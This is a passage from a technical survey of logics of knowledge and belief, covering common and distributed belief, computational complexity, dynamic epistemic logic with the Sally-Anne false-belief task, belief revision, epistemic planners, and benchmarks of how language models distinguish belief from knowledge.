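Belief causes different problems once there are several agents, even without a K operator. In another two-world model, φ is false at w and true at v. Agent a can tell the worlds apart, so its arrows lead from each world to itself. Agent b always thinks it is at v, so its arrows lead from both worlds to v. Both agents satisfy KD45.

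At w, φ is not common belief, because a believes that φ is false. At v, φ is common belief, because every arrow from v leads back to v. Since b's arrow from w leads to v, b believes at w that φ is common belief. So φ is not common belief at w, but this fact is not itself common belief there. Negative introspection therefore fails for the group, although it holds for both members.

This could matter for coordination. Suppose φ is "we have agreed to attack" and each general attacks if it believes that φ is common belief. Then b attacks alone at w. This cannot happen under S5, because whenever something is not common knowledge, that fact is itself common knowledge.

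Logicians knew that common belief keeps the consistency axiom and positive introspection when individual belief obeys KD45. It also satisfies C(Cφ → φ), where C now stands for common belief. This means that the group commonly believes that whatever it commonly believes is true, and it holds because any world an agent's arrow leads to has an arrow back to itself. Herzig conjectured that these laws were complete. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2026) proves that they are incomplete and that the missing law depends on the number of agents.

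Suppose that three colleagues are each convinced that a parcel is in a different van, and that each thinks the other two agree. Arrows lead from the actual world to three worlds, one for each van, and each of these points only to itself. With only two colleagues this pattern is impossible:

1. Suppose that paths of arrows lead from the actual world to three worlds, x, y and z.
2. Each path starts with an arrow that belongs to one of the two agents, so at least two of the paths start with the same agent.
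3. By the Euclidean property, the worlds where those two first arrows end point to each other.
4. From either of them, one can therefore reach two of the worlds x, y and z.

The same argument works with n agents and n + 1 worlds, for any n. Ågotnes proves that adding the resulting law to the known laws gives all the laws of common belief for n agents, in a language whose only attitude is the common belief of the whole group. Common knowledge under S5 needs no such law, because it obeys S5 itself for groups of any size.

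Common belief is thus less tidy than common knowledge, but it is no harder to axiomatize in a language that also includes individual beliefs. *Completeness and Complexity* adds the common operator to either S5 or KD45 with the same two axioms and one rule.

### Pooling beliefs that conflict

A group gets distributed knowledge by pooling what its members know, and it can pool their beliefs in the same way. Pooling keeps only the worlds in the model that every member considers possible.

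Under S5, every agent considers the actual world possible, so that world always remains when the agents' information is pooled. But in the model with a and b, no world remains at w, since a considers only w possible and b considers only v possible. By the truth clause, the group then has distributed belief in everything, including contradictions. *Completeness and Complexity* confirms that the consistency axiom is the only KD45 axiom that fails for distributed belief.

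The contradiction comes from the two agents' disagreement, not from a flaw in the model. A theory that allows false beliefs needs a rule for what a group can conclude when its members disagree. *Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) studies two such rules. Both use the subgroups whose members' pooled beliefs are consistent but would become contradictory if any other member of the group were added.

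Suppose one courier believes the bridge is closed, a second believes the parcel will be late if the bridge is closed, and a third believes the bridge is open. The first and third contradict each other, so the largest consistent subgroups are the first two couriers and the last two.

| Statement | First and second | Second and third | Cautious belief (both subgroups) | Bold belief (at least one) |
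|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the bridge is closed, the parcel will be late | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The bridge is closed | yes | no | no | yes |
| The parcel will be late | yes | no | no | yes |
| The bridge is open | no | yes | no | yes |

*Cautious* distributed belief requires every such subgroup to support a statement, while *bold* distributed belief requires at least one to do so. Lindqvist and colleagues show that cautious belief becomes inconsistent only if every member's own beliefs are inconsistent, and that a group never has bold belief in a contradiction. But two bold beliefs cannot always be combined into a single one, since the couriers boldly believe that the bridge is closed and also boldly believe that it is open.

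Other researchers change what the group pools. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), on multi-agent planning, computes a group's distributed belief from its members' combined observations. This belief satisfies all of KD45, including consistency, because each agent's observations are part of the actual state and so cannot contradict anyone else's. This helps with beliefs that rest on observation, but the third courier's belief about the bridge may rest on a mistaken report from someone else.

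*Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) instead merges the members' belief bases and measures how strongly the group believes a conclusion. The strength depends on how much information one could remove from the merged base and still derive the conclusion.

Modeling teams with knowledge rather than belief is convenient because the designer avoids this choice. But where team members may be wrong, such a model leaves out the disagreements that the team has to resolve.

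### How hard the reasoning is

A program that reasons with one of these logics may have to decide whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that it is true at some world of some model. For instance, a conclusion follows from an agent's information if that information together with the negation of the conclusion is not satisfiable. *Completeness and Complexity* compares how hard this is for different logics:

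| Language | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with the common operator | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a program can check a correct guess in time polynomial in the length of the formula. PSPACE contains those a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME those it can solve in exponential time. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. Adding distributed knowledge or belief changes none of the entries.

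With one agent, reasoning about knowledge is in the same complexity class as ordinary propositional logic, because small models are enough. If a formula of length n is satisfiable under S5, it is true in some model with at most n worlds. We can get such a model from a larger one by keeping only the actual world and, for each part of the formula of the form Kψ that is false there, one world where ψ is false. KD45 gives the same result because its single-agent models are almost as simple, with an actual world and one set of worlds that the agent considers possible. With several agents, the models no longer have this simple form, since what agent a thinks b considers possible may differ from what b does consider possible.

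Single-agent S4 is PSPACE-complete, and so harder than S5 or KD45, even though it includes the truth axiom. That axiom therefore does not keep single-agent reasoning in NP. S5 and KD45 both have negative introspection, which S4 lacks. A designer who gives up the truth axiom but keeps introspection does not move to a higher complexity class. Combining knowledge and belief need not raise the complexity either, since Halpern's single-agent logic with restricted entailment is also NP-complete.

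Engineers usually have a particular system to check, so their task is *model checking*, deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a given model. The basic algorithm goes through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and marks the worlds where each part is true. For Kψ or Bψ, it marks a world if every world its arrows lead to is already marked for ψ. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, whatever pattern the arrows form.

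In practice, the difficulty is the size of the model. A system of three agents with ten yes-or-no variables each can have more than a billion global states, whether the arrows represent knowledge or belief.

These are worst-case results, and two problems in the same complexity class can behave differently on typical inputs. But the results don't support the idea that researchers prefer S5 because KD45 is computationally harder.

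### What the user has to supply

The algorithm assumes that the arrows are already there, and in practice knowledge and belief differ in where those arrows come from. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, works directly with interpreted systems. According to its user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, the user describes each agent's variables, its possible actions, the rule for choosing among them, and how the variables change. The program then computes the reachable states and determines what each agent knows by comparing that agent's local states, which include any environment variables the agent can read.

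The MCMAS manual's example is the bit-transmission problem, which has 18 reachable states in this version. MCMAS verifies that once an acknowledgment has arrived, the sender always knows that the receiver knows the bit. The user doesn't have to specify the accessibility relation, because MCMAS computes it. MCK, another model checker for knowledge, also computes this relation from what agents observe, and lets the user choose whether agents remember past observations.

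The manual lists operators for time, knowledge, strategies and correct behaviour, but none for belief. A user can still express belief in φ under an assumption α as K(α → φ), which MCMAS can evaluate once the user has defined α. In the manual's example, "envworks" is true if the line carried messages in both directions in the latest round. The receiver has the bit in every reachable state where "envworks" is true, so the sender always knows that "envworks" implies that the receiver has the bit. Under this assumption, the sender therefore always believes that the bit has arrived.

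That includes the initial states, in which the sender has not yet sent anything. The sender has no clock, and its local state does not change until an acknowledgment arrives, so it cannot tell these states from later ones. The tool evaluates the formula correctly, but the assumption suits this sender poorly, and the user has to find a better one.

Belief based on plausibility needs a ranking of the states, and the manual's input format has no section for one. A user would have to encode the ranking in the model's variables and formulas, or write a new tool. Proof assistants can have similar gaps. Gamboa Guzman and Rozier used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check that S4.2 is complete for its models. They proved this only for formulas about knowledge, because the library they built on had no belief operator alongside K, and adding one would have meant developing a new theory almost from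 scratch. Stalnaker's definition compensates for the missing operator, because it translates every statement about belief into one about knowledge.

In *Graded Distributed Belief*, as in Lorini's logic, the agents' belief bases determine the extra relation, so the designer does not have to specify it by hand. An agent program that already stores its beliefs could supply them as input, much as a process supplies its local state to MCMAS. If the agents store no list of beliefs, the designer still has to provide an assumption or a ranking.

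## What happens when a false belief meets new information

A belief base or a ranking describes what agents believe at one moment, but agents keep learning. Moore left belief out of his theory of planning because an agent that is sure of a falsehood may later see evidence that rules out every world it considers possible. *Dynamic epistemic logic*, which studies how events change what agents know and believe, shows when this happens and how a designer can handle it.

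### Announcements delete worlds

The simplest event is a truthful public announcement, such as the father's statement to the muddy children. Everyone hears it, and everyone can see that the others hear it. Its effect on a model is:

**Delete every world where the announced statement is false, and keep all the arrows between the remaining worlds.**

An S5 model is still an S5 model after this operation. Each remaining world still has an arrow to itself, so the arrows are still reflexive. They are also still transitive and Euclidean, because any arrow that these properties require between two remaining worlds was already there.

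An announcement can break seriality, the property that gives KD45 its consistency axiom, by deleting every world that an agent's arrows lead to. *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) shows this with the two-world model of a false belief. The agent's only arrow from the actual world, w, leads to v, where p is true. If someone truthfully announces that p is false, v is deleted and the agent has no arrow from w, so it believes everything, including both p and its negation. This cannot happen to an S5 agent, because it always has an arrow from the actual world to itself, and a truthful announcement never deletes the actual world.

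### Events that some agents miss

Many events, unlike announcements, do not reach every agent. Dynamic epistemic logic represents such events with an *event model*, which looks like a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which determines the worlds where it can happen, and may change some facts. An agent's arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening.

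*Product update* combines the two models:

1. The new worlds are all the pairs (w, e) where world w satisfies the precondition of event e.
2. The facts at (w, e) are those at w, except for any that e changes.
3. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it had an arrow from w to v and also has one from e to f.

A public announcement is then an event model with a single event, which every agent recognizes and whose precondition is the announced statement.

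Product update preserves S5 if the agents' model and the event model both have S5 arrows. If an agent fails to notice an event, the event model has no arrow for that agent from the event to itself, so its arrows are not S5. Agents who start with no false beliefs can therefore acquire them even if no one tells them anything false.

Psychologists use the *Sally-Anne task* to test whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child is asked where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", but children under four generally say "in the box". In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) works through the task with product update.

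Just before Anne moves the marble, the model needs only one world. In it, the marble is in the basket, and Sally and Anne each have an arrow from that world to itself. The event model for the move has two events, "Anne moves the marble" and "nothing happens", and either can happen in any world. Anne can tell them apart, but Sally thinks nothing is happening in either case, so both of her arrows lead to "nothing happens".

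The product has two worlds. In the actual one the marble is in the box, and in the other it is still in the basket. Anne has an arrow from each world to itself, while both of Sally's arrows lead to the world where the marble is in the basket. This is the two-world model of a false belief again, with Anne as an observer who knows the truth. Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and Anne knows that she does.

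### Who sees the move

Bolander points out a flaw in this solution. The modeller decides in advance that Sally will miss the move and builds that into the event model. If Sally never leaves the room, the event model is still the same, so she ends up believing that the marble is in the basket even though she watched Anne take it out.

Whether Sally notices the move should depend on the situation, so Bolander adds basic facts such as "Sally sees Anne" and attaches conditions to the arrows between events. If Sally sees Anne, her arrow from "Anne moves the marble" leads back to that event; otherwise it leads to "nothing happens". Leaving and entering the room become events that change who sees whom.

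| After this step | Does Sally see Anne? | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | yes | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | no | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble | no | box | basket |
| Sally returns | yes | box | basket |

If we leave out the second step, Sally sees Anne when the marble moves, and the same event gives her the true belief that the marble is in the box.

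Conditional arrows also help model beliefs about beliefs. In another of Bolander's examples, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, but watches through the window without Mary noticing. Mary moves the chocolate to a box. John now believes that it is in the box, Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer, and John knows that she is wrong about him. With ordinary event models, the modeller would need three events for Mary's move, and their arrows would already spell out this whole pattern of beliefs. With conditional arrows, the two events from the Sally-Anne task are enough. Bolander calculates that for n agents, an ordinary event model may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events, or 513 for ten agents, to represent what two events with conditional arrows can.

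In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) gave a humanoid robot this kind of reasoning, which it uses to work out what other agents believe in first-order and higher-order false-belief tasks.

The story usually ends when Sally comes back. If Anne then opens the box in front of her, the effect is the same as that of a truthful public announcement that the marble is in the box. This deletes the only world Sally considers possible, so the model that correctly predicted her mistake now implies that she believes everything. Anne still considers the actual world possible, so she believes that Sally believes everything.

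Product update builds each new arrow from an old one, so no later event can restore any arrows to an agent that has lost them all, as Sally has.

### Allowing only harmless events

One solution is to prevent agents from having false beliefs like Sally's. Son and colleagues look for conditions under which KD45 still holds after any sequence of events. They require that, at every world, each agent considers possible some world with the same basic facts. Such an agent has no false beliefs about basic facts, though it may be wrong about what other agents believe.

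For example, a coin lies heads up in a closed box, and neither of two agents knows which side is up. Agent 1 peeks while agent 2 is looking away, so agent 2 now falsely believes that agent 1 does not know which side is up. But agent 2 still considers heads possible, so its beliefs stay consistent if someone announces that the coin lies heads up.

The events must also meet some conditions, apart from having KD45 arrows themselves:

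- Their preconditions concern only basic facts.
- If an agent may mistake one event for another, then either it also considers the real event possible, or the event it has in mind can happen anywhere and neither event changes any facts.

Son and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agents keep consistent beliefs through any number of events. The conditions cover truthful announcements of basic facts, public or private, as well as observations and physical actions that everyone sees.

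The restriction on preconditions matters. If someone truthfully announces that agent 1 knows which side of the coin is up, the announcement rules out every world agent 2 considered possible, because agent 1 does not know this in any of them.

Sally's case falls outside the conditions because Anne's move changes a fact and Sally doesn't consider it possible that the move is happening. Son and colleagues give a similar example with three agents, one of whom doesn't notice that a box has been opened. The agents start with S5 arrows, but a public announcement that the box is open leaves the agent who missed the opening believing everything. If that agent had suspected the box might have been opened, its beliefs would have stayed consistent.

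Sally would also avoid the problem if she considered it possible that Anne had moved the marble, but then she would no longer believe that it was in the basket. The guarantee holds for agents who are never mistaken about basic facts, so it doesn't cover the errors that most need correcting.

Son and colleagues also discuss an earlier result by Andreas Herzig, Jérôme Lang and Pierre Marquis that updates preserve KD45 if every event can happen in every world. Under this assumption, if w points to v and e points to f, the pair (v, f) exists, so (w, e) has an outgoing arrow. Son and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, since nobody can open a locked door without a key. It would also rule out truthful announcements, which inform people only because they cannot happen in worlds where the announced statement is false.

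### Ranking what Sally thinks happened

A plausibility ordering lets Sally hold her false belief and later correct it. Suppose that while she is out of the room, she considers both events possible but finds "nothing happens" more plausible than "Anne moves the marble". Under Baltag and Smets's rule for combining rankings, the world where the marble is in the basket then becomes more plausible than the world where it is in the box, so she believes it is in the basket, as the task requires. When Anne opens the box, the basket world is eliminated. The box world is now the most plausible one left, so Sally believes the marble is in the box.

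Bolander expects to need models of this kind for false-belief tasks in which someone says something untrue or has to revise a false belief. But the modeller has to rank the events for Sally in advance, including events she doesn't believe are happening. If the model leaves out "Anne moves the marble" as something Sally could consider, she can't use the ranking to revise her belief.

### Revising beliefs without a ranking

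Another approach keeps the ordinary belief arrows and adds a rule for repairing them. The standard requirements for such a rule are the AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. An agent should accept the new information, and its beliefs should then be consistent unless the information itself is contradictory. If the information does not conflict with its existing beliefs, the agent should simply add it and draw the consequences.

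These postulates concern a single agent. Thielscher and Son (2026) write in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* that there is still no established theory of how to revise a Kripke model of several agents' beliefs. They adapt the postulates to the case where one agent acquires a new belief about the facts, and add a requirement that any other agent's beliefs stay consistent if they were consistent before.

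The adapted AGM postulates are easy to satisfy. Thielscher and Son give a simple rule that satisfies them all, their simplest, but call it far too drastic for practical use. If the new belief conflicts with the agent's old ones, the rule discards everybody's beliefs about the facts and adds only the new one. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally would learn that the marble is in the box, and Anne, who put it there, would forget where it is.

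They therefore propose a rule based on event models. If the new information is compatible with some of the worlds the agent considers possible, the agent keeps only those worlds. If it is compatible with none of them, the rule changes the facts in each world just enough to make the information true. The other agents think nothing has happened, and their beliefs about the facts stay the same.

For Sally, the rule takes the world where the marble is in the basket and moves the marble to the box. She ends up with a consistent and true belief about the marble, and Anne forgets nothing. But the rule gives Sally an arrow to the altered world, and from there her arrow leads to an unaltered copy of the old world. So she believes that the marble is in the box, and also believes that she believes it is in the basket. This violates the introspection axioms of KD45. The adapted postulates do not rule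 this out, because they cover only beliefs about the facts. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for beliefs about beliefs to future work.

In *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem by revising a formula instead of a model. The formula lists the alternatives that each agent considers possible. An alternative may contain another agent's list, but never directly a list for the same agent. KD45 agents are always right about their own beliefs, so omitting such a list loses no information, and there is no second copy of Sally's beliefs that could come to contradict the first.

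The revision rule works through the lists from the outside in. In each list, it keeps the alternatives that are compatible with the new information. If none are compatible, it revises each alternative separately, which may mean revising the lists inside it. At the innermost level, it changes as few basic facts as it can. Sally's list contains one alternative, "the marble is in the basket". Given the background rule that the marble is in exactly one place, this becomes "the marble is in the box". Huang and colleagues prove that if the old formula and the new information are each consistent, the result is consistent and implies the new information.

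They also distinguish learning about the world from changing it. Suppose a robot believes that either the door is open and the light is on, or the door is closed and the light is off.

- If the robot *sees* that the door is open, it should discard the second alternative and conclude that the light is on. This is *revision*.
- If the robot *opens* the door, it should change each alternative separately. The door is then open in both, and the robot still doesn't know whether the light is on. This is *update*.

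Event models also distinguish observations from physical actions, giving observations preconditions and physical actions effects. Thielscher and Son's rule blurs this distinction. When an observation contradicts every alternative the robot considers possible, the rule changes each alternative separately, so the robot treats a correction to its beliefs much as it would a change in the world.

Working with formulas has its own drawbacks. Converting an arbitrary formula to the required form can make it exponentially longer. The language can also express common knowledge only of background rules that never change, so when one agent tells another something, the modeller has to write out several levels of "a believes that b believes" and stop at some finite depth.

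### Planning with other agents' beliefs

Predicting what agents will believe helps a program choose what to do next. In *epistemic planning*, the goal may concern beliefs as well as facts. In Bolander's example, Anne plans to deceive Sally by asking her to go outside and moving the marble while she is away.

Huang and colleagues built a planner called MEPK around their revision and update rules. In one of their problems, two agents start in the middle of three rooms, and each of two boxes is in one of the end rooms. Agent 1 has to find out where the first box is, and agent 2 where the second is. MEPK's plan branches on what the agents see. Agent 1 goes to the left room and looks for the first box. If it is there, agent 2 goes to the right room and looks for the second. If it isn't, agent 1 can infer that the first box is in the right room, so it looks for the second box in the left room and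 tells agent 2 the result.

They compared MEPK with two planners that translate the problem into ordinary planning, which doesn't represent beliefs. Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner's planner assumes every agent sees every action, so it needs to represent only knowledge. Christian Muise and colleagues' planner handles beliefs, but only up to a fixed depth of nesting, and cannot represent the belief that a box is in one room or another. The table gives total times in seconds.

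| Problem | MEPK | Kominis and Geffner | Muise and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 2 boxes in 4 rooms, 2 agents | 0.14 | 0.05 | not tested |
| Finding 3 boxes in 4 rooms, 2 agents | 1.83 | 27.87 | not tested |
| Finding 4 boxes in 4 rooms, 2 agents | 76.63 | 2,115.98 | not tested |
| Telling a secret to some agents but not others, 3 agents | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The same with 7 agents | 13.88 | not tested | 0.20 |
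| Sharing secrets at a party, 4 guests, beliefs nested 2 deep | 0.14 | not tested | 1.82 |

On the largest box problem, the planner that uses knowledge took more than 27 times as long as MEPK. But it spent nearly all of that time on translation, and its search took only about 2 seconds, compared with 77 for MEPK. The difference in total time therefore reflects the planners' designs more than how much computation knowledge and belief require. Huang and colleagues attribute MEPK's slower search to its more general formulas.

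MEPK's running time depended much more on the number of possible observations than on how deeply beliefs were nested. On an assembly-line problem with two agents, going from two levels of nesting to seven raised the time from 0.01 to 0.14 seconds. In a card game where players question one another about their cards, going from four players to five raised the number of possible observations from 48 to 100 and the time from 0.02 to 28 seconds.

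Other planners work directly on Kripke models. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, describes a trade-off between two ways of specifying actions. Some planners have built-in rules for physical actions, observations and announcements, and work out what everyone will believe from who is watching. This saves the user work but allows only those types of action. Others let the user write any effect, but require a list of every change in belief, and it is easy to leave one out. Fabiano proposes a planner that lets users define their own event models to represent lies, misconceptions and how far agents trust one another.

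Newer work on these planners has focused on speed. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, present a planner called deep, which rebuilds Fabiano's earlier planner, EFP. They train a neural network to estimate from a Kripke model how many actions away the goal is. The planner uses this estimate and the number of actions already used to choose which models to try first.

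On 66 test problems with a limit of ten minutes each, the guided planner solved 59, while a planner using blind search solved 61. The guided planner examined far fewer models, typically 64 compared with 242, but took about as long because running the network takes time. It did worst on the party problems, where few plans work and a small error in the estimate can misdirect the search. In a separate comparison on 75 problems, a network trained on only two kinds of problem solved 64, slightly more than the 62 solved by the best of four hand-designed methods.

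These experiments measure how quickly a planner finds a plan, not whether agents recover from false beliefs. Briglia and colleagues use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably because the distinction is outside their paper's scope.

### Plans that no algorithm can be sure to find

Faster search also cannot ensure that a planner will stop when no plan exists. Product update can make a model larger with every event, because one world may combine with several events. The resulting worlds may agree on all the basic facts and still differ in what the agents believe about one another, so there is no upper bound on the number of models a planner may have to examine. A planner that tries shorter plans before longer ones will eventually find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

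Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether a plan exists. In 2013, Guillaume Aucher and Bolander proved that this remains true when the actions change only what agents know or believe, not the facts. Their result holds even for two agents under S5, so modelling knowledge instead of belief does not make the problem decidable.

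Practical planners avoid the problem by restricting what they can represent, often by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested. Researchers have also found classes of planning problems that an algorithm can always decide, some using only polynomial memory. But these classes usually exclude actions that make any agent more uncertain, which rules out most false-belief tasks.

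## Whether language models keep knowledge and belief apart

The planners and robots in the earlier examples use formulas or models that a person wrote in a formal language. An agent built from a language model has no such record of what it believes. Its information is in its *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and in the text of the current conversation. Nobody can look up an entry such as "the bridge is closed" in the weights, and the model's answers may be false.

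Researchers can use exam questions to test whether a language model reasons correctly about what people know and believe. A high score does not show whether the model has knowledge or beliefs of its own.

### The KaBLE benchmark

KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation", is an exam about the difference between the two attitudes. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced it and tested 15 models. The version they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 24 models and has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The tasks put true and false statements into fixed forms of words, including these:

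- "I know that X. Is it true that X?" This tests the truth axiom, as do tasks that put one claim to know inside another ("James knows that Mary knows that X").
- "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" The truth axiom does not hold for belief, so the model has to judge X for itself.
- "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" This tests whether the model acknowledges a belief. The right answer is yes, even if X is false.
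- "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" This tests the same thing in the third person.

To acknowledge a false belief, a language model has to allow Bp and ¬p to be true together, as KD45 does, instead of treating belief like S5 knowledge.

In the truth-axiom tasks, general knowledge is often enough to determine whether X is true, so a model may answer correctly while ignoring the word "know". The acknowledgement tasks avoid this problem, because a model that only checks whether X is true gets the answer wrong when X is false.

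Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the journal version, gives the results as averages. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
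| Drop in acknowledging a first-person belief if it is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy on third-person beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they were not applying the truth axiom to belief in general. They went wrong when the false belief was the user's own. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 per cent".

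### Checking the fact instead of answering the question

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause. They tested ten open-weight models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family, on the first-person acknowledgement task, using 18 expressions rather than only "believe".

With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. We would expect this if the models check the statement and then assess whether the user's attitude is correct, since someone who doubts a falsehood is right.

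The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In about 43 per cent of sampled responses, the models checked whether the statement was true, though the task did not require it. When the statement was false, 25 per cent of these responses were correct, compared with 76 per cent of the others. To test whether the checking causes the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check lowered it to 37 per cent.

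These models can therefore separate a belief from the facts, but they often answer the wrong question. This is a less serious fault than the 2025 results suggested, although Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models. The instruction that corrects this fault could also stop a model from correcting a misinformed user.

The choice of verb also affects people. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 models and uses stories like the Sally-Anne task. When the text used "thinks", both models and people leaned towards the object's old location, where it no longer was. "John thinks it is in the box" may weakly suggest that it is not there. Patterns in ordinary text can explain the average size of this effect in people, but not the effect of what the character had seen.

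### A sentence that may be true but that nobody can believe

Another test uses sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Moore of autoepistemic logic) noticed that such a sentence may well be true even though nobody can sensibly assert it.

KD45 gives part of the explanation. The formula p ∧ ¬Bp is true in many models, but no agent can believe it. An agent that did would believe p and also believe that it does not believe p. By positive introspection, it would also believe that it believes p, and the consistency axiom rules out contradictory beliefs.

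Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, built 200 of these sentences and asked 12 models whether a speaker who sincerely said them made sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. The models accepted them more often when the speaker was not asserting anything. If she was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose on average by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 without it.

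However, the models did not seem to reach their answers by thinking about what the speaker believes. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker in a particular situation could say and, separately, which situations a speaker could be in if she said a particular sentence. The two sets of answers did not match. When asked what a speaker could say if she has evidence of rain but believes that it is dry, the models chose only "It is not raining". But when asked who could say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", they included her. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning, so they were probably recalling a rule about sentences of this kind.

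### Puzzles with computed answers

Dynamic epistemic logic can supply any number of test problems, because a program can work out the answers. In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) generated variants of the muddy children puzzle and used SMCDEL, a model checker, to label the correct answers under S5. Across four sizes of GPT-3, larger models did not clearly perform better. GPT-4 solved 70 per cent of a sample of 20 problems, while two human researchers averaged 94 per cent on a larger sample.

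Those scores are now out of date. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen 3 reasoning model solved nearly all the standard puzzles with ten agents. They did so even when a new story, written for the test, replaced the muddy children with gymnasts waiting to hear whether they had reached a final.

But a model can solve the standard puzzle with a formula, without tracking what anyone knows. If k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children first know their own state in round k − q + 1. With two muddy children and "at least one", that is round 2, as in the earlier example.

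The formula stops working if each agent sees only some of the others. One then has to go through the possible worlds:

1. List every world that fits the announcement.
2. For each world, work out which agents would know their own state.
3. Delete the worlds where these are not the agents who actually said that they knew.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further round.

In this version, Gabay and colleagues announced that at least eight of the ten agents were marked. That leaves only 56 worlds at the start, which a short program can handle easily, but the language models could not. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing between "yes" and "no" gives about 0.5, Gemini and Qwen scored between 0.50 and 0.61. GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the well-known stories and 0.56 on the new ones, so familiar wording may have misled it. Newer models have since replaced these, and the scores don't show what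 the best current ones can do.

The puzzles also test only knowledge, since nobody in them lies, misses an event or has to give up a false belief. Even a perfect score would not show that the solver has any understanding of other minds. Sileo and Lernould point out that a logic program solves all their problems, though we might be uncomfortable saying that it has a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

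A language model can delegate these problems to a checker, which is very good at solving them. Tang and Belle's *ToM-LM* (2024) delegates reasoning about other minds to an external checker. *DEL-ToM* (2025) leaves the reasoning to the model but gives the model extra computing time and uses dynamic epistemic logic to supervise the result.

Delegation works only if the translation into logic is right, because the checker will solve whatever problem it receives, even a mistranslated one. If the translation uses S5 knowledge in place of belief, describing the user's false belief about the brain produces a contradiction, because anything known in S5 must be true. Thielscher and Son mention language models as an emerging application of epistemic reasoning, where the aim is to plan conversations around what users believe. Some users will be mistaken, so such a system needs a belief operator and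 a way to revise beliefs.

### Where a model's own beliefs might be

The accounts of knowledge and belief in earlier sections pick out different things in a language model.

If we treat the model as part of an interpreted system, its local state consists of its weights and the text so far. That state gives it little knowledge of the outside world, because a user can type "the bridge is closed" when it is open, and training texts contain errors. Like a byzantine agent, the model mostly has beliefs that depend on an assumption, such as the user's honesty. The analysis is more useful for an agent that reads reports from a reliable tool, because a designer can establish what each report guarantees.

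One could instead look at the model's answers, an approach based on Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine. But a language model may answer differently when a question is reworded.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one belief lies behind the different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they put 16 questions, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, and then used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula was

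**log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,**

where α and β depend on the question and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

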